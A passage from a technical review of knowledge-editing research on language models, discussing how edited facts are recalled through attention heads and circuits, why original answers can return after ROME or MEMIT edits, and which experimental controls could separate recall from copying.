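In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) tested which part of the attention output identifies the relation. They trained simple classifiers to pick the relation out of five candidates, using vectors taken just before the object in four Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was about 90% with each head's full output, and about 65% with only what each head took from the subject's last token. Most of the relation information therefore seems to come from elsewhere in the prompt. The 65% is far above chance (20%), perhaps because the relation affects what heads take from the subject, or because some relations apply to people and others to places.

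*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the relation changes which heads read the subject. Chughtai and colleagues had found only a handful of heads in Pythia-2.8b whose attention to the subject depended on the relation, all for facts about countries. Niwa and colleagues found the effect in all four models they tested, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used prompts whose answer depends on a year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". At every layer, changing the relation affected how attention to the last subject token was distributed across heads far more than changing the year did.

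The researchers then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation, and removed the contributions those heads drew from the last subject token. This changed the top answer for 52% to 67% of prompts, depending on the model. Removing contributions of similar size from randomly chosen heads changed it for only 8% to 12%.

An edit could therefore also fail if a new wording of the relation brings in a head that favours the original object more strongly than the heads that were active while ROME searched for its new value. Niwa and colleagues didn't test edited models, and ROME's high scores on paraphrases suggest that simple rewording rarely makes an edit fail this way.

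Their results on years matter more for prompts with added context. They let either only the subject tokens or only the last position read the year, and measured how much each route favored the right answer over an answer from another year. The subject route accounted for 64% to 75% of the combined effect for political and other offices, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. For teams, then, most of the year's influence bypassed the position where ROME and MEMIT edit. On the direct route to the last position, MLP layers there turned the year into a preference for one team.

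A word outside the subject can therefore help select one of several objects that the model associates with that subject. If the original object is still among them after an edit, a suitable context word might make the model more likely to recall it, without that word's influence passing through the edited position. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from unedited models and a single prompt format, in which the year always came first.

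### Locating and editing facts at the relation words

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) notes that most editing methods still work through the subject, and lists relation-aware editing as future work. Some researchers have tried working through the relation instead.

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, repeated the noise-and-restore test on 1,207 facts, but added the noise to the relation words instead of the subject. Restoring higher MLP layers and middle-to-upper attention layers helped most, whereas with noise on the subject, restoring lower MLP layers had helped most. They conclude that attention modules also encode a significant part of relational knowledge. But information about the relation can reach other positions only through attention, so restoring attention output should help even if the attention weights store nothing about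 the relation.

The paper also compares edits made "from the relation perspective" with edits made from the entity perspective. In GPT-2 XL, relation edits with ROME succeeded on 99.99% of relation tests but only 27.92% of entity tests. Entity edits succeeded on 99.93% of entity tests and 96.12% of relation tests, though success on relation tests fell to 74.46% with rephrased prompts. The paper gives little detail on how the two kinds of edit differ in practice. The gap shows that success on one kind of test doesn't guarantee success on the other, but it's weak evidence that the model stores relations and entities separately.

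Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, turned a similar analysis into an editing method called RETS. They added noise to the relation words and found that restoring outputs at the last relation token, which is also the last position, helped far more than restoring them anywhere else. In GPT-2 XL, the words that the logit lens ranked highest at that token fitted the relation increasingly well up to about layer 36 of 48. They infer that the model extracts the object from these candidates. But the subject's information also ends up at the last position, so the result doesn't show that the fact itself comes from the relation words.

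RETS rewrites the MLP output matrix in layer 36, with a key taken from the last relation token. That key says little about the subject, so a plain edit there would change the same fact for many other subjects. RETS therefore adds a constraint to ROME's formula:

Ŵ = W + Λ((C + K_r K_rᵀ)⁻¹k*)ᵀ

K_r holds keys from prompts about other subjects, whose outputs the edit should leave unchanged. Without this constraint, the score on other subjects fell from 68.6% to 35.1% in GPT-2 XL.

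The method addresses the problem of edits changing unrelated facts about the same subject, which is separate from the return of old answers. When ROME edits GPT-2 XL to make Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese, the model's answer for his club also changes from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua. With RETS, the answer remains FC Barcelona. The last column of the table below shows how often such unrelated facts stay unchanged.

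| Model | Method | Paraphrases | Other subjects | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | RETS | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | RETS | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

Original answers return more often after RETS edits than after ROME edits. In GPT-2 XL, the original object remained more likely than the new one on 28.5% of paraphrases with RETS, against 3.6% with ROME. The keys at the last relation token help explain this, because paraphrases of the same fact had an average key similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.54 for prompts about different subjects. An edit stored under such a key will often apply weakly to a paraphrase. RETS also made the generated text less fluent, which Liu and colleagues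 attribute to the added constraint.

The same group returned to editing at the subject in a follow-up, *Causal Path Alignment* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They found that after 100 ROME-style edits in GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, the new answer depended much more on MLP outputs at the last subject token than the old answer had. Dependence on the last relation token rose much less. They argue that the edit ties the new object to the subject almost regardless of the relation. Their method first finds a vector at the last relation token that produces the new object, then chooses the subject's new MLP value so that the model arrives at that vector. They report that this better protects other facts about the subject.

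If a standard edit promotes the new object almost regardless of the relation, changing the relation words shouldn't weaken that effect much. So if the original answer returns when only those words change, the more likely cause is a stronger contribution from elsewhere, such as an attention head that the new wording activates.

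## Evidence from circuit searches: recall is spread over many components

To find a set of components that is enough to recall a fact, a circuit search removes the connections between components that make little difference. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, call what remains a knowledge circuit. Splitting a logit by component doesn't identify such a set or show which earlier components a head depends on.

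### Removing connections one at a time

Each component reads the sum of what earlier components have written to the residual stream, so nearly every component has a connection to every later one. To remove the connection e between two components, Yao and colleagues replace the first one's share of what the second one reads with zero. All other components still receive that share. They then measure how much the answer's log-probability falls:

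S(e) = log p(o | s, r) − log p_without e(o | s, r)

If S(e) is below a threshold, the connection e stays removed for the rest of the search. At a threshold of 0.02, the search keeps only connections whose removal lowers the answer's probability by at least about 2%. One search in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, takes a day or two.

The researchers searched for circuits that recall 14 kinds of knowledge. They scored each circuit by Hit@10, the share of prompts for which the right answer is among the ten highest-ranked words. On the facts used to build them, circuits with under 10% of the graph scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.98 for the full model. On held-out facts, the circuits averaged 0.47 and the full model 0.44, while random circuits of the same size scored zero. Scores varied widely between relations.

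| Relation | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, held-out facts | Circuit, held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark's country | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Person's native language | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Country's capital | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Work location | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

The fruit circuit failed even on the facts used to build it. The capitals circuit recalled every capital it was built on and none of the held-out ones, but the full model also scored zero on the held-out capitals. The full model's zero is hard to interpret because, according to the paper's appendix, GPT-2 medium has the right capital in its top ten for all 24 countries in the dataset. Some relations also have so few facts that a handful of prompts can change a score a lot.

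Yao and colleagues suggest that circuits sometimes beat the full model because other components add noise. The scoring rule points to a more specific reason. S(e) is negative when removing a connection makes the answer more likely, so the search discards connections that make the answer less likely. A circuit therefore shows which components can produce an answer, but leaves out much of what competes with that answer in the full model.

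The search can also miss a second route to the same answer. Suppose two heads both supply "French" and either one is enough. Removing the first changes little, so the search drops it. The search then keeps the second, because the answer now depends on it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that such redundancy hides components from searches that work by disrupting the model. A component outside the circuit could therefore still recall the fact.

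### The circuit for one fact

For "The official language of France is", the logit lens shows "French" reaching the top rank at the last position after the MLP in layer 17. The heads that feed this MLP include L14H13 (layer 14, head 13), a relation head that promotes words such as "language", and L14H7, a mover head that attends to "France" and whose output already contains "French". L14H7 also connects directly to the model's output. After layer 17, another relation head (L18H14) and another mover head (L20H6) raise the probability of "French" further.

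L14H7 depends mainly on an earlier relation head, L7H14, whose output includes the names of several languages, such as "Arabic". Yao and colleagues suspect that L7H14 activates the mover head, but they didn't test this.

They also considered whether L14H7 only carries the name "France", as in Lv and colleagues' account, but rejected this because the probability of "France" at the last position stays close to zero. That is fairly weak evidence on its own, since a later MLP layer might be able to use information about France that the logit lens can't decode. The head's own output contains "French", which is stronger evidence that the head extracts the answer.

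Removing a head from the circuit gives some idea of what it contributes. Without a mover head, "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" became more likely, so the model still favoured languages but had lost information about France. Without a relation head, words such as "a" and "that" became more likely.

ROME and MEMIT leave all these heads unchanged. Editing the heads could affect other facts, because the circuits share heads. L7H14 also appears in the circuit for official currencies, and L21H12 appears in the circuits for countries' languages, cities' countries and people's birthplaces.

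In GPT-2 medium and large, the correct answer rises in rank gradually over many layers. In TinyLLaMA, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it rises sharply around a few layers, and fewer late heads have a recognisable role. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models' capacity for storing knowledge may explain the difference. Recall may be less spread out in TinyLLaMA, but the evidence is limited to average ranks and a few example circuits.

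### Circuits after an edit

Yao and colleagues also searched for circuits in edited GPT-2 models. In their main example, they used ROME to make the model complete "Platform Controller Hub was created by" with "Intel". Before the edit, mover head L15H3 attended to "controller" and wrote "controller" at the last position. After the edit, the head wrote "Intel", which was the top-ranked word by layer 15. The head's weights hadn't changed, so it must have read "Intel" from the edited subject vector.

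Fine-tuning an MLP layer, by contrast, made that layer write the new answer directly. When the researchers fine-tuned layer 0, its MLP alone raised the logit of "Intel" by more than 10. After either kind of edit, the model also named Intel as the creator of Windows Server.

Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may add signals to the circuit without altering what the model has stored, and *One Mask to Rule Them All* concludes the same from reversing edits. The Intel example is better evidence that edits add signals than that they leave stored facts unaltered. Intel did create the Platform Controller Hub, but the unedited model gave that answer almost no probability. The edit therefore added a fact the model lacked, and there was no well-known original object that could have survived.

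The search on the edited model also used "Intel" as its target. Searching for a circuit that still produces the original object would test more directly for an alternative recall route. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, propose something similar for unedited models in which a common fact interferes with recall of a rarer one. They adjust the threshold to find a circuit that favours the rarer answer.

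Two-step questions produced a different failure. The researchers changed the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China, then asked for the official currency of Mugler's home country. The edited model answered "China". A mover head that had extracted the answer to the second step now extracted "China". Unlike the Picasso prompt, this one contains the edited subject, and the edit was so strong that the new country replaced the answer to a question about currency.

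The unedited model may not have worked through both steps. GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA still gave the right final answer when Yao and colleagues deleted the words for the first step. A direct association with the answer could bypass an edited fact about the home country. In the Mugler case, however, this association would start from the same name where the edit takes effect, so the edit could override it too. Most of this evidence, like the evidence on Intel, comes from single cases.

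Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, used gradients to estimate the importance of each connection in GPT-2 Large on 100 two-step questions. Early MLP layers mattered most up to layer 10. A second cluster of important MLP layers appeared around layers 17 to 22, and both heads and MLP layers mattered in layers 29 to 35. They also compared one two-step question, about the language associated with the developer of the game *Crysis 2*, with the one-step question that names the developer, Crytek. The components that only the two-step question used were mostly in the middle and late layers.

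An edit to the layers that matter for the one-step question could miss these components. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's accuracy was 61.5% on one-step questions and 12.5% on questions with two to four steps. But accuracy doesn't measure how often the model gave the original answer, so the gap could also come from failures like Mugler's. Zhao and colleagues then use circuits to choose which weights to edit.

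### Edits that work away from where the fact seems to be

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined whether Meng and colleagues' noise-and-restore test, also called causal tracing, predicts where an edit will work. They ran it on the MLP layers of GPT-J for 652 facts that the model completes correctly. Many facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by

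rewrite score = (p_after(o*) − p_before(o*)) / (1 − p_before(o*))

The score is the increase in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, the tracing result explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits did slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing results (a correlation of −0.13).

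One reason for caution is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. Much of the variation probably comes from that layer, leaving little variation among the others for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects. They also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing the fact, and the tracing result never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

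Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that earlier or later layers add. If they are right, the original fact may remain intact in those other layers. Their main measure can't confirm this, because it covers only the new object's probability on the edit prompt and doesn't test whether the original object returns on other prompts.

Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation. They think recall needs several transformations of the subject's vector, and that an edit succeeds by changing one of them, regardless of where the fact is stored.

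For most facts, the researchers had found a second set of layers that could produce the answer, and the two sets seem fairly interchangeable. For about a third of prompts in both LLaMA and Qwen, combining early layers from one set with later layers from the other still produced the right answer. But the depth of the alternative sets depends on the method. When the researchers gave the skipped layers an earlier vector from the same subject, instead of vectors from a different one, the alternative sets ended almost four layers later on average in LLaMA. The exact depths are therefore a poor guide to which additional layers an editor should change.

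### How later layers make up for a missing one

Removing a component can also change how much other components contribute. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output from unrelated prompts. They then compared the fall in the top-ranked word's logit with the amount the layer had directly added to it. If later layers' contributions didn't change, the two numbers would match.

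The logit usually fell less. In one example, removing the attention output in layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top-ranked word also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text, in several model families. They measured

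self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right word's logit and ΔDE is the change in what the head itself adds to it. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Later layers rarely made up for the whole loss, and the amount varied widely from prompt to prompt. For some prompts the right word's logit even rose.

Some of this repair, possibly 30%, comes from normalisation. Before the final prediction, the model divides its vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so dividing by this smaller size makes the remaining components larger. The logit can then recover without any other head compensating for the missing one.

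*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how widely compensation can spread, using a well-studied circuit that copies a name from earlier in the prompt. In the intact model, three main heads add 2.52 to the right name's lead over the wrong one, eight known backup heads add 0.57, and the other 133 heads subtract 0.77. When the three main heads are removed, the backup heads add 1.68 and the others add 0.39. The heads' total falls only from 2.31 to 2.07, and slightly more than half of the recovery comes from heads outside the known backups.

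*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes the idea that such heads respond to damage. It argues that some heads already suppress the answer in the intact model, and do so more when other heads promote it more strongly. Removing the promoting heads therefore weakens the suppression too. This kind of redundancy is also not universal. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the circuit that represents whether something is alive and searching again did not reveal a strong, compact backup circuit, though a more widely distributed backup remains possible.

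### Why an edit may not trigger the same compensation

Removing a component reduces support for an answer, whereas a ROME edit removes some support for the original object and also adds strong support for a new one. A head that becomes active when the last position contains no answer may stay inactive after an edit, because the new object is present there.

Components that lower the logit of the top-ranked word may also act on a different word after the edit. For example, they may lower the logit of "basketball" before the edit and that of "baseball" afterwards. This could weaken the edit even if no component recalls basketball. On the edit prompt, ROME's search for the new value already accounts for such effects. Normalisation may also have a different effect, since an edit that makes the final vector larger would shrink the other contributions.

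The interventions are also in different places. McGrath and colleagues changed the output at the last position, while ROME changes an early or middle MLP layer at the last subject token. Between these two points, attention extracts the fact, and the interventions may affect that extraction differently.

A direct test would measure how much each unedited component adds to the logit of the original object on the same prompt, before and after the edit. Self-repair would mean that the contribution increases after the edit. If the contribution is positive and stays about the same, the component is still supporting the original object but is not compensating for the edit. Either could help restore the original answer. Cao and colleagues found that middle layers suppressed the original object when edits succeeded, which suggests that self-repair did not occur in those cases.

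### Editing the circuits themselves

In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) edited the circuits they found in GPT-2. These circuits are sets of individual weights, which they selected by training a mask on classification tasks, such as judging whether statements like "A cat is a kind of animal" are true. They then fine-tuned either the circuit or all the remaining weights to install false facts, such as that a British Shorthair is a kind of dog, and set the weights they weren't editing to zero.

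The fairest comparison is between a circuit with half of the weights and the other half. Before editing, the circuit gave the true answers higher probabilities than the other half did. After editing, the new answer had a median negative log-probability of 7.78 in the circuit (a probability of about 0.04%) and 0.0126 in the other half (about 99%). Random halves showed no clear difference. Smaller circuits were even harder to edit, but they also had fewer weights to change.

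This suggests that it's easier to install a new answer in weights that matter less for the old one. If fine-tuning the whole model works the same way, it could leave many of the weights that support the original answer nearly unchanged. But a model with half its weights set to zero is very different from a normal one, and editing the full model worked best. A circuit for a grammar task also resisted the edits, so the resistance may have little to do with where these facts are stored. Ge and colleagues did not test ROME or MEMIT.

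### Larger and newer models

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for factual questions in much larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the circuit has 234 components and 3,412 connections and preserves 88% of the model's behaviour. In Llama-70B, it has 489 components and 9,234 connections and preserves 81%, so the larger model's circuit is bigger but preserves less of its behaviour. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) cites earlier work that also found circuits in larger models to be denser and harder to isolate, and examines whether a different architecture could make them easier to study.

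The work on Llama-70B nevertheless suggests that factual knowledge is relatively concentrated. The model's factual circuits divide into separate groups of components more clearly than its circuits for other language tasks, with modularity scores of 0.69 to 0.78. But a circuit can divide clearly into groups and still include hundreds of components, and the modularity score falls as the models get larger.

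Results from GPT-2, the model used in most of these editing experiments, may also not hold for newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. In Llama 3, the layer above an edited MLP might therefore cancel part of the new value, and how much it cancels could differ in contexts that ROME's search didn't cover.

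## Original answers that return: prompt tests and interventions in edited models

Most of the evidence on attention heads so far comes from unedited models or from prompts on which an edit worked. Xie and colleagues studied edits that fail. They edited three models, added context that made the original answer return, and looked for the components responsible.

Their formal definition of superficial editing sets two conditions for the edited model f′:

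f′(x) = o* and f′(a ⊕ x) = o

Here x is a prompt that asks for the edited fact, a is added text, and ⊕ joins the two. The model gives the new object when prompted with x alone, and the original object when a comes before x.

### How often the original answer returned

Xie and colleagues based all the added text on the original object. Some of it is a summary of up to three sentences from the object's Wikipedia article. Some is the object's name, repeated several times. The rest is questions that contain the whole original fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

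They used two measures. OM is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the original object. OP is the share in which the original object is more likely than the new one:

P(o | a ⊕ x) > P(o* | a ⊕ x)

OP is usually a little higher than OM, because the original object can rank above the new one while some other word ranks above both. On facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, the gap could be wide. For AlphaEdit in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Wikipedia text, OM was 27.3% and OP was 90.9%.

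The table gives OM for facts from CounterFact. AlphaEdit is a later locate-then-edit method that constrains the weight change to protect unrelated knowledge.

| Model | Added text | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Wikipedia summary | 55.0% | 52.8% | 72.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Repeated name | 61.7% | 40.2% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Question | 38.4% | 37.2% | 34.5% |
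| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Wikipedia summary | 56.0% | 34.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Repeated name | 52.6% | 30.7% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Question | 64.2% | 37.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Wikipedia summary | 59.5% | 74.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Repeated name | 48.7% | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Question | 68.5% | 66.3% | 55.4% |

Without the added text, the same edits had an efficacy of at least 98%. No method was consistently the most robust. MEMIT had the lowest rates of the three methods in the smaller Qwen model and mostly the highest in the larger one.

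These percentages don't measure how often edits fail among all facts, because the test set contains only cases where at least one of three editing methods had already failed. Xie and colleagues took facts that the unedited model knew and edited them separately with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to compute the weight changes. For each method, they kept only the prompts that brought back the original answer, and then they pooled the results. The rates for the three methods should therefore add up to at least 100%, however rare such failures are among all facts. For LLaMA3-8B with Wikipedia text, they add up to 143%.

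The researchers didn't use AlphaEdit to select the prompts, so its high failure rates show that a prompt that makes one method fail often makes another fail too. But these aren't base rates either, because the test set contains only hard cases. Calculating a base rate would require knowing how many prompts the researchers tried before filtering.

### Patching the subject and the last position

To find where the answer changes, Xie and colleagues patched vectors from the run with added text into a run on the plain edit prompt, one token and one layer at a time. They recorded the final probabilities of both objects. The plain prompt doesn't contain the added text, so any effect of that text must come through the patched vector.

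Copying the vector at the last subject token had an effect mainly in early layers, where it lowered the probability of the new object but didn't make the original object more likely than the new one. Copying the vector at the last position had an effect mainly in later layers, where the original object did become more likely than the new one. Xie and colleagues call this the "Reversal of the Residual Stream".

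The method guarantees part of this result, because copying the last position's vector after the top layer reproduces the original answer no matter what caused that answer. Copying the vector from lower layers had much less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the last position receives the original object late in the network.

The researchers then used the logit lens to compare the input and output of each late component. The original object was always less probable in an MLP layer's output than in its input. In some late attention layers, such as layer 27 of LLaMA3-8B, it was much more probable in the output. They concluded that attention probably causes the reversal.

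The logit lens isn't a strong reason to rule out the MLP layers. Lv and colleagues described an MLP layer that moves a model from a country to its capital, even though the layer's output decodes to neither word. Zeroing the late MLP layers would be a better test, but Xie and colleagues ran that kind of test only on attention.

### Removing late attention

In the run with added text, they zeroed the output of selected late attention layers, such as layer 27, then repeated the patching at the last position. The original object no longer overtook the new one.

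They next looked at individual heads. For each head h, they applied the logit lens to what it writes at the last position and read off the probability of the original object:

LOPH = softmax(W_U W_O^h x^h) at the entry for o

W_O^h is the head's output matrix and x^h is the vector that enters it. Xie and colleagues simultaneously zeroed every head with a score above 0.1. The table shows the average probabilities of the two objects before and after the zeroing, with the added text in place.

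| Model | Method | Original object | New object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 55.7% → 40.0% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 55.0% → 37.3% | 13.8% → 22.2% |

In LLaMA3-8B with ROME, the original object's probability fell by 21.6 points while the new object's rose by only 4.2, so most of the lost probability went to other words. The original object still led by about 15 points. It also stayed ahead in the other five settings, so these heads explain only part of the reversal.

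The true share could be larger, because other components may have compensated for the missing heads, as Rushing and Nanda found in unedited models, and because the cutoff of 0.1 leaves out heads that each add a little. But the researchers chose these heads because their output promotes the original object, so some drop was to be expected. Niwa and colleagues compared their chosen heads with randomly chosen ones, and a similar comparison here would show how much of the drop is specific to these heads.

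### What the singular vectors show

Xie and colleagues also asked what the output matrices of these heads contain. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W_O^h = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

The head's output is then a weighted sum of the vectors u_i, called left singular vectors:

W_O^h x^h = Σ λ_i u_i, with λ_i = σ_i v_iᵀx^h

The vectors u_i are fixed directions in which the head can write. The prompt determines how much of each direction the head uses.

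For each head, the researchers selected the 5% or 10% of these directions that contributed most to the original object, added them up, and decoded the result. After ROME edits to LLaMA3-8B, the top 5% of directions in one layer 27 head (L27H20) placed the original object among the five highest-ranked words in 64.4% of cases, compared with 4.5% for the new object. The original object's rate was much lower in some other heads, such as L23H27 (6.1%). Removing the selected 10% of directions while the model ran lowered the original object's probability from 61.4% to 48.6% and raised the new object's from 16.1% to 22.7%.

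Five of the heads analysed in LLaMA3-8B after ROME edits also appear in the analysis of MEMIT edits. This suggests that the heads' role isn't specific to one editing method.

The evidence is too weak to establish Xie and colleagues' conclusion that these directions encode the original knowledge. They chose the directions for promoting the original object, so we would expect them to decode to that object and not to the new one. A head that only copies names from the prompt also needs directions in which to write them, so finding such directions doesn't show that a head encodes the knowledge.

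A better test of storage would be to pass the subject's name through the head's full value-output matrix with no prompt, as Geva and colleagues did in unedited models. If "United States" alone produced "Biden", the head's weights would contain the link. Xie and colleagues report that late heads and their singular vectors play a similar role when models trained to forget information reveal it again, so the pattern isn't limited to knowledge editing.

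### A weaker edit and stronger heads

Xie and colleagues attribute the original answer's return partly to late heads and partly to the added text weakening the edit at the subject. They applied the logit lens to the last subject token and found that the added text made the new object less probable in the early layers, such as layers 5 to 15 of LLaMA3-8B. The original object still ranked below the new one there. So the added text seems to weaken the new answer at the subject without restoring the original one.

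One possible cause is a lower s(k), the share of a ROME edit that takes effect. The added text comes before the subject, so attention in the lower layers can change the key that enters the edited matrix. Xie and colleagues didn't measure s(k), but Yan and colleagues saw it fall when they added long unrelated text.

The two causes can also work together. In the invented example of Michael Jordan, basketball led by 4 before the edit and baseball led by 4 after it, so the edit shifted the scores by 8. Suppose the added text reduces the edit to 60% of its strength. The shift is then 4.8, and baseball leads by only 0.8. A head that adds 1 to basketball's score is enough to bring back the original answer. With the edit at full strength, the head would have to add more than 4.

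Only the heads could be an alternative recall route, but it's not clear how much the heads and the weakened edit each contribute. Reversing the patching could help test this. The subject's vector from the plain run would be copied into the run with added text, so the edit would be at full strength at that position. If the model still favored the original object, the weakened edit couldn't be the main cause.

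### Recalling or copying?

The main objection to reading these results as recall is that the copying problem in the Biden example affects nearly the whole test set. The repeated names and the questions contain the original object by design, and a Wikipedia summary usually includes the name of its topic. A late head that copied the name from the text would pass every test that Xie and colleagues applied to the heads, because it would write the original object at the last position, and removing the head would make that object less likely.

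Their own patching result gives some reason to suspect copying. When they put the weakened subject vector into the plain run, the original object didn't overtake the new one, even though the late heads were all in place and could read the vector. If the heads could recall the original object from the weakened subject alone, this should have been enough. The reversal apparently also needs something that the added text supplies elsewhere in the prompt, which could be the name itself or a cue that makes the heads recall the fact more strongly.

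*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* shows how to distinguish attention heads that recall a memorised answer from those that copy an answer from the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick gave unedited models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. A head that promotes the memorised answer, Warsaw, can't be copying it, because Warsaw doesn't appear in the prompt. For each head, they computed the difference between its contributions to the logits of Warsaw and London.

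In Pythia-1.4b, researchers multiplied the value vectors of one memory head in layer 15 by −0.7, which reverses its contribution. Across 62,992 prompts, the share of stated answers rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the memory head had a smaller effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%. The researchers suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because MLP layers also hold facts.

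Yu and colleagues also looked at the memory head's weights without a prompt. The singular vectors of its value-output matrix decode largely to words related to geography, such as Italian and Naples, while those of the in-context head form no clear clusters. This is better evidence of stored knowledge than the singular vectors in the edited models, because they didn't select the vectors by the answer they were looking for. It also shows that such a head can be limited to one subject area. On CounterFact, which covers many other kinds of facts, the same intervention lowered both the memorised and the stated answers, and the model gave more invalid ones.

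In the experiments on edited models, the memorised answer and the stated answer are the same word. A high score for "Biden" could therefore come from a memory head or an in-context head, and we cannot determine which from the score alone.

The depth of the heads also doesn't show whether the model recalls the original object or copies it. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models. In every model family, the logit lens clearly separated the memorised answer from the stated one only in the second half of the network. One would therefore expect to see the original object in late layers in either case.

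When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, between 85% and 97% of answers followed the statement in every Pythia model, which makes copying especially plausible for the repeated names. They repeated a whole sentence rather than a bare name, so the comparison is loose. The wording of the prompt also had a very large effect. Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital in the question format, but preferred it in 95% of cases after "Of course, the capital of". Failure rates for edits could be similarly sensitive to wording when they are measured with a few fixed kinds of added text.

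A head's role can change with the prompt, so the copying heads identified on separate prompts may not be the ones that matter after an edit. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested Gemma-2b with a single false sentence and with a longer, coherent passage that supported the false answer. Two of the four heads with the strongest effect on the stated answer in the first test had the opposite effect in the second. A head that reliably favours the memorised answer may also do so without recalling it. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers the possibility that such heads suppress copying in general, in which case they would also suppress a true statement in the prompt.

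### Controls that would separate them

A simple control would be to name the wrong person in the prompt. The edited model would first read "Is Angela Merkel the President of the U.S.?" and then complete "The President of the United States is". If it answers Merkel, it is copying. If it answers Biden, it must have recalled the name, because the name isn't in the prompt. If it gives the new president from the edit, then the original answer returns only when the text names or suggests it, but the model could still be either copying the name or using it as a cue for recall.

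Attention blocking could answer that remaining question. The experimenter would keep Biden's name in the prompt but, in the later layers, stop the last position from attending to any of the added text. Blocking the name alone wouldn't be enough, because other words in the question may have picked up the name in earlier layers. The added text could still weaken the edit at the subject, and the late heads could still read the subject. *Competition of Mechanisms* found that the main copying heads attend to the stated answer, so the block would stop them from copying it. If Biden still scored higher, copying by those heads couldn't explain the result.

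### Context that doesn't name the original answer

Another approach leaves the original object out of the added text. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, built CHED, a benchmark that does this for 21,782 facts from CounterFact. For each fact, they collected words that the database Wikidata links to the subject, the original object or the new object. They preferred rare words because a common one such as "English" is linked to thousands of facts. They then had a language model write a sentence of at most 20 words around each linked word, without using the subject or either object.

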